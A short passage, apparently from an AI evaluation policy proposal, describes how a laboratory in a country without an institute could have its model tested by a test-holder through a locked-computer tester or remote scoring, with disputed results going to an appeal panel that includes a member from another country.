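A laboratory in a country without an institute would still need a way to use the test. The holder could send it a tester with a locked computer, or run the test remotely on the laboratory's model and return only the score and a list of any technical failures. Neither requires another copy of the annex. The laboratory would have to trust the holder's score, so it should be able to take a disputed result to the appeal panel, which should include at least one member from outside the holder's country.
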